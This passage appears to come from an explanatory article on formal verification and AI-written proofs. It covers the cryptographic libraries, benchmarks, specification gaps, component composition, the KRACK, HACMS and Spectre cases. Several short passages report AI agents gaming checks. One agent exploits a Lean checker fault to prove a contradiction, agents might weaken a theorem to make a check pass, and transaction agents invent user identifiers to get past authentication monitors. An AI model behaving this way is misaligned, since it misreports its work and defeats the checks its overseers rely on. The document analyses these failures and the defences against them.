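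The physicist Max Tegmark has presented the foundation's tools, meant to let many people and AI agents share the work. For curve25519-dalek, a library that does the elliptic-curve arithmetic for libsignal, a public map shows which functions call which others and how far each one has been verified. Contributors pick up open tasks from a public list, and the foundation publishes instructions for AI agents on writing specifications and proofs.

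This work verifies Rust source code, so its proofs don't by themselves cover what the compiler does. DeepMind's proofs don't require trusting the compiler, but they assume that the low-level cryptography works. Each project could therefore cover some of what the other leaves unproved. A proof about curve25519-dalek could replace one of DeepMind's assumptions if someone showed that the proved result matches the assumption and that the compiled library behaves as its source does.

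Microsoft's project is closer to routine engineering. In 2025 Microsoft announced that it would verify new algorithms written in Rust for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows and Azure use. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that the code that ships rarely looks like the algorithm in the published standard, because engineers rearrange it for speed and for particular processors. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where engineers and AI agents prove that the code computes what the standard defines. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes the first public release, which includes code, specifications and proofs for the hash function SHA-3 and for ML-KEM, a key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers.

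The engineers write ordinary Rust, not a special subset for verification, and they keep optimising it. Lean quotes Son Ho, who works on the project, as saying "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." SymCrypt is a favourable case, though, because it implements published standards, as HACL\* does. The team therefore had far less to decide than DeepMind did when it defined what it means for a conversation to be secure.

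### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks help show how often AI systems fail, which case studies can't do because people choose which ones to publish. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs with proofs that the programs meet the specifications. They called this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program loosely and accepts what the model writes.

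| Language | How proofs are written | Specifications | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | The model adds hints and a solver does most of the proving | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust) | Similar, but the code must also satisfy Rust's rules about memory | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | The model writes most of the proof itself | 7,141 | 27% |

The problems differ between the languages, so proof difficulty alone doesn't explain the gaps. On an older and easier task, adding missing hints to existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

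The 2025 figures are now out of date, and vendors claim nearly perfect scores on some sets of problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* gives 100% for Aleph, the company's own system, and 96.8% for Aristotle, made by its competitor Harmonic. These scores apparently refer to VERINA, a collection of 189 Lean programming tasks from 2025, and not to the vericoding benchmark, so they can't be compared with the 27%.

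VERINA scores models separately on writing the code, the specification and the proof. In the first tests, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 61.4% of the programs, 51.0% of the specifications and only 3.6% of the proofs right, with one attempt at each. If the vendors' claims hold up, writing the proof, the hardest of the three tasks, has become almost trivial for problems of this size.

But a benchmark that supplies the specification doesn't test specification writing, which took most of the Signal team's effort. Somebody still has to choose a statement worth proving and notice if it omits something. The benchmark problems are also short and self-contained, so a model could solve all of them and still struggle with a system like libsignal, where it first has to decide which lemmas to prove and what each component may assume about the others.

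Logical Intelligence also reports that Aleph has contributed more than 12,000 lines of checked proof to ArkLib, a library that the Ethereum Foundation uses to verify cryptography for blockchains. Contributions to real projects test more of the work of verification than a benchmark does, but the company chose which ones to report.

### Searching for bugs in the checker

An AI system that makes millions of attempts at a proof also tests the proof checker. Training and search favour whatever the checker accepts. If the statement is false, or merely very hard to prove, exploiting a fault in the checker may be the easiest way to get a proof accepted. An OpenAI agent has already used a fault in Lean to produce proofs of a contradiction. Such faults matter more as proofs get longer, because no person will read 6.5 million lines and notice an odd step.

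If each proof has to pass several independent checkers, a false one can get through only if they all share a fault. If one checker accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug, and the proof helps developers find it. Running a second checker doesn't take much computing time. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker for Lean, written in Lean itself, that could check Lean's main library of mathematics and ran only 20% to 50% slower than the original. Checkers are not fully independent, though, because two programmers can misread the same document in the same way, or one can copy the other's mistake.

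A stronger defence is to verify the checker. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) proved, down to the machine code, that *Candle*, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, accepts only statements that follow from the rules of its logic. Lean's logic is much more complex than HOL Light's, and by 2024 Carneiro had taken only the first steps towards a similar proof for his Lean checker.

Even a verified checker requires some trust. The Candle proof was checked by another proof assistant, and it assumes that the logic is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Moving the risk from a program to the logic it implements is still an improvement, because mathematicians have studied these logics for decades without finding a contradiction, while programmers regularly find bugs in checkers.

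Engineers can also look for the problem directly by asking agents to prove statements known to be false, such as that either of the two buggy versions of Signal is secure. If an agent "proved" one of these statements, either the checker or the specification would have to be wrong.

None of these defences helps if the agent proves a different statement from the one people approved, so AlphaProof Code compares each proof with the approved specification. The definitions that the specification uses need the same protection, because an agent that could redefine "secret" could get a misleading proof accepted without exploiting a bug in the kernel.

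### Proofs that break when the code changes

A proof covers one version of a program, so it may need updating when the program changes. For seL4, these updates took a lot of work. Changes to proof tools can also break old proofs, even though the theorems are still true. For example, a new release of Lean can rename a lemma or change what an automatic procedure does.

Software changes are especially likely to break proofs about binaries. If developers recompile libsignal with a newer compiler, the instructions may change order or use different registers and addresses, even though the source code is the same. About four-fifths of the Lean lines for Signal connect the specification to one particular binary, so even a small update could invalidate many of them. A proof about Rust source code, like those for SymCrypt, stays valid when the compiler changes, but it has to assume that the compiler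 is correct.

The loop that writes proofs can also repair them when code changes. The old proof is usually a good first attempt, and the proof checker shows exactly which steps no longer work. Lean reports that SymCrypt's proofs adapt as engineers rewrite the code for new hardware. It also describes work on the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects programs that might use the same memory in conflicting ways. With AI helping to repair proofs, the work took 27 working days, against an estimate of five to six months.

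Those reports come from people who build or promote the tools, and the five to six months is an estimate of work that nobody did. The explanation is still plausible, because repair is often repetitive and the checker rejects any bad repair. The next few versions of libsignal would better test whether the labor savings last, since the theorems have to be restored for each new release. Unless agents can do this with little human help, Signal will soon be shipping code that the proof no longer describes.

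Engineers can at least make sure they notice gaps in what their proofs cover. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi criticised gaps in some verified cryptographic libraries and compared those libraries with Amazon's. Amazon's projects have the same kinds of gap, but Amazon states that only parts of its libraries are verified, rechecks the proofs automatically after every code change, and keeps a machine-readable record of what they cover.

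When a proof fails after an update, the new code may be wrong, in which case the developers should fix the code and keep the theorem. An AI agent told to make the check pass might weaken the theorem instead, so people have to approve any change to the specification, as they did the original. Sometimes the specification does need to change. When Signal moved from its older Double Ratchet to the Triple Ratchet, repairing the old theorem was not enough, because someone first had to decide what the new protocol should guarantee.

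## Whether the specification says what people meant

A bug in a proof checker can let through an invalid proof, which a second checker may catch. Adding checkers won't catch an error in the specification, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid. Most of the human effort on AlphaProof Code went into the specification.

### A specification for sorting

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output is in order. This Lean program ignores its input and returns an empty list:

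```lean
def mySort (_input : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem output_in_order (input : List Nat) :
    (mySort input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that each number in the output is no larger than any later one. Lean accepts the proof for a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. A program that always returned [1, 2, 3] would pass too.

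The specification has to require that the output is in ascending order and that it is a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring equally often in both. If the second requirement were only that the output be as long as the input, a list of zeros would satisfy the specification. With the rearrangement requirement, [3, 1, 2] can only become [1, 2, 3], and every other list of whole numbers also has exactly one permitted output.

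The specification still doesn't limit running time. A program could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in order, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion a second. The program could also use all the machine's memory, or send a copy of the list to a stranger. Ruling these out requires a model that includes more than the output. A limit on running time needs a model that counts steps. A ban on leaks needs a model of everything an outsider can observe, and a theorem that any two runs differing only in their secrets look the same to that outsider.

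When a program sorts records instead of numbers, more than one output can again meet the specification. If the hospital triage tool sorts patients by urgency, two equally urgent patients can go in either order. A tool that always put the latest arrival first among equally urgent patients would meet the specification, but someone who came in early could wait all night.

Experts also write and approve specifications with such gaps. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both arrays, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. An automated check found that the specification also needed to require every element found in both arrays to appear in the result.

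One of Lahiri's own examples has a similar gap. A user asks for a function to "remove duplicates", meaning it should drop every number that occurs more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri's specification requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input and no other numbers. The output [1, 1, 3, 4] meets this specification, even though it contains a duplicate.

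### Systems without a natural specification

In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the contract research company Galois, argues that most software lacks the kind of agreed definition that a sorted list has. He thinks the most useful formal specifications are mathematically simple and easy to reason about, draw a clear boundary around the system, have the agreement of its designers and users, and change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have specifications like this, and they are also where formal verification has succeeded. Once such a system has a good specification, Dodds expects verifying it to be expensive but not difficult. He doubts that anyone can write a precise and coherent specification for a web browser or a word processor.

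Such systems have many informal specifications, including manuals, tests, slide decks and what the team remembers, but these are incomplete and contradict each other. Dodds's clients have given him anything from two slides to 7,000 pages of requirements. When his team finds that a system doesn't match the document, the client may say that it doesn't matter, or that they changed it six months ago. When he asks whether the specification should allow some behaviour, clients often haven't thought about it.

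Dodds's main example is PDF, which has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. People tend to blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs non-standard files, and each does it slightly differently. His team could not say whether most of the files in a large collection were good or bad. Galois spent several years formalising PDF in a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, but the resulting specification didn't describe what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do.

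Someone could still formally specify a strict PDF reader that rejects every file outside a precisely defined subset, and then prove the reader correct. But it would refuse many of the files people receive, so few people would use it. Strictness seems to be less of a problem in network protocols. Lahiri reports that AI agents in a system called 3DGen turned the prose of published standards into formal specifications for 20 network formats, and a verified tool generates parsers from those specifications.

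More systems may also become easy to specify. Dodds acknowledges that compilers and microkernels are easy to specify only because researchers spent half a century developing ways to do it. His evidence that such systems are rare comes mostly from his own projects, but the browser and the triage tool fit his argument well.

### Proving less than full correctness

Engineers can often avoid the problem by proving only part of what they want. The Rust compiler guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language makes no memory errors, whatever the program is for. Browser developers could therefore rule out a whole class of security holes without defining what a browser should do. Dodds gives Rust as an example, and he counts each test case as a small partial specification that is useful straight away.

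Another useful partial specification is non-bypass, which requires every action of a given kind to go through a particular check. A bank could prove that no payment leaves unless two employees approve it, without specifying which payments they should approve. Partial specifications can also be proved one at a time. A team can prove memory safety first and non-bypass later, and if the code hasn't changed, both theorems hold.

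This is a good reply to Dodds, but a program that never pays anyone also satisfies the bank's rule, just as the empty list satisfied the rule about order. Programs can also follow a rule in form only. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with AI agents that handle transactions. Monitors blocked up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The experiment tested monitors rather than proofs, but a proof that every request goes through authentication would not help if the check accepts invented identifiers.

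### The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi

A partial specification can also leave out a fact that another proof needs, as happened with WPA2, long the standard protection for Wi-Fi. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, by He, Sundararajan and colleagues, proved in 2005 that WPA2's "four-way handshake", in which a device and an access point agree on a key, was correct. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains how Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 in 2017 without contradicting that proof.

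The handshake has four messages:

1. The access point sends the device a random number.
2. The device chooses its own random number and combines both with a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password, to compute a session key *K*. It sends its number to the access point, which computes the same key.
3. The access point sends the key for broadcast traffic, with a code that shows it knows *K*.
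4. The device acknowledges this and installs *K*, which means that it starts encrypting with it.

The device numbers each packet it encrypts, and it resets the count whenever it installs a key. The key *K* and the packet number *n* determine a string of bits, F(*K*, *n*), which the device combines with the message *p* by the operation ⊕ (exclusive or) to produce the encrypted packet *c*. Combining with the same bits twice cancels them out. If the device ever uses the same *n* twice with the same key, an eavesdropper can therefore combine the two packets and remove the encryption:

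> *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*p*₁ ⊕ F(*K*, *n*)) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ F(*K*, *n*)) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

Anyone who knows or guesses *p*₁ can now work out *p*₂ without knowing *K*. Researchers had proved two things that seemed to prevent this:

During the handshake, *K* stays secret, and the device and the access point each confirm who the other is. Encrypted messages are secure if *K* is secret and the sender never repeats *n* with the same *K*.

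The handshake theorem proves only half of what the encryption theorem assumes. The other half is that *n* never repeats. That depends on when the device installs the key, which the handshake proof did not model.

To exploit this, an attacker gets between the two machines by imitating the access point on another radio channel, and then blocks message 4. The access point gets no reply, so it sends message 3 again. The device accepts it, installs the same key a second time and resets its count, so its next packets repeat numbers it has already used. The attacker can then read the traffic. The handshake theorem is still true, because the attacker never learns *K* and can't impersonate either side in a handshake.

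Proving that the software followed the standard would not have prevented the attack. The original standard had pseudocode for processing some of the messages, but none for when to process them. A later amendment added a detailed description, in which the device accepts message 3 again even after finishing the handshake. Windows and iOS violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, which protected them from the attack on the four-way handshake but not from a similar attack on the broadcast key. Some Linux and Android devices were more vulnerable than the standard required. They wiped the key from memory after installing it, apparently because of a remark in the standard, so the second time they installed an all-zero key.

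The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), blames the fact that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently never together. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* defends the original proofs, arguing that their scope was limited on purpose and that a clear account of what a proof covers should show other researchers where to look next. That is right in principle, but it took twelve years for anyone to publish an attack through this gap. Galois also admits that verification researchers are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure", which makes people less likely to look.

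The first repairs also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that their countermeasures would work, and in 2018 they found ways round both these and the different one that the standards body, IEEE, had adopted. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks (*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, 2020). Such models usually treat encryption as perfect, which would have hidden the problem, so theirs let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. The model reproduced the attacks when it included no countermeasures. After they added some of the later ones, an automated prover showed that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. This shows that people can analyse the handshake and encryption together, even for a standard of more than 3,000 pages. But Cremers and colleagues already knew about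 the attacks, so their success doesn't show that they would have found them in advance.

### How people check a specification

Besides reproducing a known attack, engineers can check a specification by trying to prove facts that ought to follow from it. For sorting, one such fact is that any two permitted outputs for the same input are equal. The proof fails if the specification requires only that the output be in order, since [] and [1] are then both permitted for any input. For WPA2, a natural choice would have been that the device never repeats a packet number with the same key. Engineers should also check that their assumptions can all be true together, because contradictory assumptions make every theorem provable.

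Running the specification on examples is easier, if the language allows it, as Cryptol does. Galois developed Cryptol for specifying cryptographic algorithms. In Scott (2026), a talk about the language, a specification for flipping all the bits of an eight-bit number correctly returns 255 when the input is 0. Examples like this can show that a specification forbids the right answer, but they are less useful for showing that it permits wrong ones.

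To find out whether it does, engineers can deliberately introduce mistakes. They can change the program and see whether the proof still goes through, or do what DeepMind did when it put old bugs back into Signal. Lahiri describes a method that works before anyone has written the program. It takes a correct output, alters it in various ways, and measures what share of the altered outputs the specification rejects. For the input [3, 1, 2], whose correct output is [1, 2, 3], five alterations give these results:

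| Altered output | In order | In order and the same length | In order and a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 2] | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| [] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 2] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 2, 2] | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| [2, 2, 3] | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Share rejected | 20% | 60% | 100% |

A score of 100% covers only the alterations somebody tried, and Lahiri notes that these should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make. Altering the output also can't reveal that a program is too slow or leaks data. Still, the method found the empty-list fault that the expert reviewers missed. Across the evaluation, automated measures found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

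Another check is to have two people write specifications separately from the same request, then use an automated solver to look for an output that one permits and the other forbids. If the solver finds one, either somebody has made a mistake or the request was ambiguous. For example, two readings of "remove duplicates" give different results on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], because one keeps a single 2 and the other keeps none. If neither person thought about running time, though, both specifications will omit it and the comparison won't reveal the omission.

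People still have to review the specification, since only they know what they wanted, but those who know most about the subject often can't read the formulas. A nurse is unlikely to spot a missing "if and only if" in Lean, but could say whether a particular patient is in the right place in the queue. Showing reviewers examples and consequences as well as the formal text therefore makes their review more useful.

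### When language models write the specification

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications a machine can check. These can be a few tests, conditions the program checks as it runs, full logical specifications for proof, or descriptions in a special-purpose language from which a tool generates the program. A user can start with tests and move to fuller specifications when the risk justifies it. In one experiment, language models wrote conditions that the outputs of functions in large Java projects should meet, and these conditions caught one in eight real bugs in a standard collection.

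Language models are much better at writing specifications that a computer can read than at writing the right ones. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for stating the starting situation and the goal. GPT-4o, given no examples, wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. The best model with additional training got 34.2% right. About three-quarters of GPT-4o's valid translations were therefore wrong, and a planner would have accepted them. Dantas and colleagues report a similar pattern for temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Leading models wrote valid formulas over 90% of the time, but the formulas often did not express the intended rule.

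GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. Planetarium also tests planning problems rather than safety requirements, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty. But better scores wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Planetarium can count wrong translations because someone has already written a correct one for each planning problem, and its software checks whether the model's version is equivalent. A hospital that asks a model to formalise a new requirement has no correct version to compare with.

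One way round this is to ask the user about particular cases. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which they give different outputs. It shows the user a possible output for such an input, and the user replies "yes", "no" or "undefined". If someone wants the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might show [2, 2] as the output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. If the user replies "no", TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. It also saves the tests the user approves and uses them to check later versions.

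In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Its questions also had clear answers, because a programmer can usually say what should happen to a short list of numbers. Two doctors might disagree about how long a triage tool may keep a particular patient waiting, and asking them more yes-or-no questions would not tell the programmer whom to follow.

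## From verified components to a verified system

A system can be faulty even when everyone agrees on what each part should do and each part does it. For example, researchers had separately proved that WPA2's handshake and encryption were secure, but the encryption proof assumed something that the handshake proof didn't establish.

A component claim is a theorem about one part of a system, such as a parser or a kernel, proved under assumptions about everything that part interacts with. A system claim covers what all the software, hardware, people and surroundings do together. Passengers care that nobody falls out of a moving train, which is a system claim, but engineers mostly prove component claims about the train's software.

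### The assume-guarantee rule

Engineers combine component claims by the assume-guarantee rule. Suppose component A supplies something that component B uses:

> If A guarantees G whenever E holds, and B guarantees H whenever G holds, then A and B together guarantee H whenever E holds.

Logically, this is just a chain of two implications. It is useful because engineers can verify each component separately and later replace one with any other that has the same guarantee.

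Suppose A is a train's speed sensor and B controls the doors. E is that the wheels turn as the train moves, G is that the controller has the train's speed, and H is that the doors never open above 2 km/h. If the two teams interpret G slightly differently, the doors can open on a moving train:

| Difference | The sensor guarantees | The controller assumes | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Speed in metres per second | Speed in km/h | The sensor sends 1.9 and the doors open at 6.8 km/h |
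| Timing | The speed was right when measured | The speed is right now | A reading of 0 arrives a second late, when a train accelerating at 1 m/s² has reached 3.6 km/h |
| Order | Every reading arrives | Readings arrive in the order sent | A delayed 0 from the last station arrives after newer readings, and the doors open at full speed |

Both proofs are valid in every row. But the sensor team proved one statement, G₁, and the controller team assumed another, G₂, so someone also has to prove that G₁ implies G₂. That proof is easy to forget because it isn't part of verifying either component.

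To repair the example, the sensor could send the speed in km/h with the time of each measurement, and the controller could ignore any reading more than 0.1 seconds old. A train accelerating at 1 m/s² gains 0.36 km/h in that time, so the controller is safe if it opens the doors only when the reading is below 1.6 km/h. The system claim now also depends on the sensor's and controller's clocks agreeing and on the train never accelerating faster than 1 m/s².

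Programmers apply the same rule to functions. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of a function that reads four bytes from an address without checking that they exist. The function is safe if its caller always supplies four readable bytes, so an AI agent writes this as a contract, and an automated solver checks the function against it. The agent then has to show that each caller meets the contract. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a faster method, in which many agents verify different functions at once, each assuming contracts for the other functions, and then reconcile any incompatible contracts.

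The connecting proof is harder to check when the teams used different tools. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) cites only one earlier attempt to combine a proof about a neural network in this way with a proof about the machine it controls, and that attempt used pen and paper. The paper proposes a shared specification language so that a proof assistant can check the connection too.

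### When each component relies on the other

The rule doesn't work as it stands if A's and B's guarantees depend on each other. Suppose two programs each copy whatever number the other last sent. Each guarantees that it never sends a wrong number, provided it never receives one. If both start with a wrong number, they will send it back and forth forever without either breaking its guarantee.

Circular reasoning becomes valid if three extra conditions hold. Both programs must start correctly, each guarantee must depend only on what the other did earlier, and any violation must happen at some definite step. Engineers can then prove this about each program:

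> If the other program's messages are correct up to step *n*, this program's messages are correct up to step *n* + 1.

By induction, every message is correct, as with the invariant for the bank transfers. The argument doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If each program is guaranteed to reply once it receives a message, both can meet that guarantee while waiting forever for the other to send one.

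Two components can be hard to verify separately even when the reasoning isn't circular. *The Complexity of Interference* (2026) examines an algorithm by Ben-Ari in which one component reclaims unused memory while another is still changing the memory. Ben-Ari's own proof was wrong, and several other authors made similar mistakes. The usual method is to specify which changes each component makes and which it tolerates. It fails here because the argument for one component depends on the other's private variables. The paper proposes proving a property for every value such a variable could have, but its proofs are not yet fully machine-checked.

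### Bugs around verified code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives if one crashes. The team spent more than eight months reading code and testing the systems with faulty networks and disks. They found 16 bugs:

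| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting verified code to the operating system and network | 11 | A server crashed if a client's request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a test program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that any program had passed if the prover crashed |
| The protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | |

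Many of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer were mismatches like those between the sensor and the controller. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. If the network delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between would lose data.

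One crash happened in code generated from a verified program whose proof didn't cover memory use. When a Verdi server tried to catch up after missing more than 500,000 requests, another server ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls.

The other specification bug shows how little a proof may require. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried out each request only once, but the specification didn't require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover it.

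Finding no protocol bugs is good evidence for verification, because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over a year in four unverified systems, 12 were in the protocols. But those systems were much larger and had many users, so the counts aren't directly comparable. The study also excluded bugs in operating systems, hardware and the core of the verifiers, so it can't show that these parts are safer than the connecting code.

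Compilers show the same pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, the tool that later found no wrongly compiled code in CompCert. Csmith generates random programs that each have only one correct result, so the team could find bugs by compiling each program with several compilers, running the compiled versions and comparing their results. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including some in earlier versions of CompCert.

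Six of the CompCert bugs silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which prepares the program for the verified passes. In one, the compiler mishandled a comparison between −1 and a value of 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from the formal model of PowerPC assembly code, which put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The developers had assumed that the assembler would reject numbers that were too large, and it did. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to more of the front end.

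AI-written proofs don't remove this problem. Ten AI agents built and verified the compression library lean-zip. Testing found no memory faults in the library, but it did find one in Lean's runtime. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing the output of its own compressor returns the original data, if that data is under a gigabyte. The theorem doesn't cover files an attacker has made by hand.

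kirancodes.me reports that a 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the runtime fault. The file claimed to contain almost 2^64 bytes, and lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proof, passed that number to the runtime without checking it. A slightly smaller false size made the program request more memory than the machine had and crash. Lean (2026) fixed the runtime in version 4.29.1, where such a request now produces an "out of memory" error.

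Running a second proof checker doesn't always help, either. In July 2026, someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it (Openwall, 2026).

### HACMS: a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether verified components could protect a whole vehicle from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the "Air Team" developed its methods on an open-source quadcopter and then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry up to two pilots.

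Professional hackers, the "Red Team", first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to documents and source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it stop responding to its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The Air Team then gave the quadcopter a new processor and operating system. They rewrote much of its flight control and communications in Ivory, a language designed to rule out memory errors. A tool called AGREE used assume-guarantee contracts to verify properties of the whole system from a model of its components. The result had about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance" code, for which the team proved three properties:

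- The software is memory safe.
- It drops every message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender.
- If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The Red Team got another six weeks with the source code and could not break in by radio.

In the second phase, the engineers added unverified software. They gave the quadcopter a second computer, which ran seL4 with two separate partitions. One held the critical code, including all communication with the ground. The other ran Linux and a camera application, and had access to the camera and Wi-Fi hardware. Boeing set up the helicopter's software in a similar way.

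This time the Red Team had full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. They could not get out of the partition or disrupt either vehicle's flight. When they attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight, they destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flying kept working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

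The partition made the combined proof easier because the guarantees for the critical code didn't depend on Linux behaving well. If component A keeps its guarantee whatever component B does, nobody has to verify B. The engineers could therefore verify a small part of the software and leave the rest unverified.

In the final phase, the team replaced part of the helicopter's flight control with code generated from Ivory. They also proved the correctness of a component that detects when the helicopter is on the ground and of a runtime monitor that stops it from leaving a permitted area. In demonstrations, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived infected could make the helicopter leave that area.

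HACMS is strong evidence that verified separation can contain a determined attacker. But the Red Team's failure in a six-week test doesn't prove that every possible attack would fail. The original quadcopter also had no security, so ordinary authentication would have stopped some of the first attacks. Since the engineers changed the design, the language and the operating system together, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

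The programme also considered only some kinds of attack. Fisher and colleagues assumed the hardware was correct and concentrated on mistakes in the software. An attacker could still jam the radio and stop valid messages from arriving. The theorems about messages also don't show that the vehicle will avoid a building or a crowd. They would all still hold if an operator with the right credentials flew the quadcopter into someone.

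### Properties that do not add up

Some properties of components carry over to the system they form. If neither of two programs ever writes outside its own memory, a system made of both won't write outside their combined memory. Properties involving secrecy, timing and resource use often don't carry over.

Suppose a secret *s* is a whole number from 0 to 99, and *r* is a random number from the same range. One component publishes *r*, and another publishes the remainder when *s* + *r* is divided by 100. Each published number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, whatever the secret is, so neither component alone reveals anything about *s*. Anyone who sees both numbers can recover *s* by subtracting *r* from the remainder, modulo 100. A proof of secrecy therefore has to cover everything an observer can see together.

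Suppose two tasks each need 6 milliseconds of processor time and must finish within 10. Each can meet its deadline alone, but if both start at the same moment on one processor, the second finishes after 12 milliseconds. It could finish even later, because each task can push the other's data out of the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. Memory limits can cause the same kind of problem, since two programs that each need 600 megabytes won't both fit into 1,000.

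Programs can also block each other. To transfer money safely, a bank's software might lock the paying account and then the receiving one. If one transfer goes from A to B while another goes from B to A, each can lock its first account and then wait forever for the second. Either transfer would have finished if it had run alone. The usual fix is a system-wide rule, such as always locking the lower-numbered account first.

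Engineers can make timing and memory easier to combine by giving each component a fixed share. If a task gets the processor for 5 milliseconds in every 10, another task can't take that time away, though it may still affect the cache. But any time or memory a component doesn't use is wasted.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Even if a proof covers every program on a machine, the processor can still leak information. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that used processor features that most formal models left out.

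Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Consider this C code, where `data` is an array of bytes:

```c
if (i < length)
    y = table[data[i] * 4096];
```

The check prevents the program from reading past the end of `data`. In one form of Spectre, an attacker gets round it as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of *i*, so the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
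2. The attacker then supplies an *i* that is too large. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret byte beyond the end of `data` and uses it to choose an entry in `table`.
3. The processor finds that the check has failed and discards both values, but the table entry stays in the cache.
4. The attacker times how long each of the 256 possible entries takes to read. The fast one reveals the secret byte.

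Meltdown used similar early execution to let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on many Intel processors.

The forbidden read never happens in a model that has only registers, memory and completed instructions. A proof that the program stays within the array is therefore still valid, and so is a proof that the addresses it reads never depend on a secret.

Researchers can add caches and early execution to the model and prove stronger theorems. But processor makers keep many details of their designs secret, and a new design can introduce a new leak. Compilers and operating systems have added defences, some of which slow programs down.

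### Recent attempts to verify whole systems

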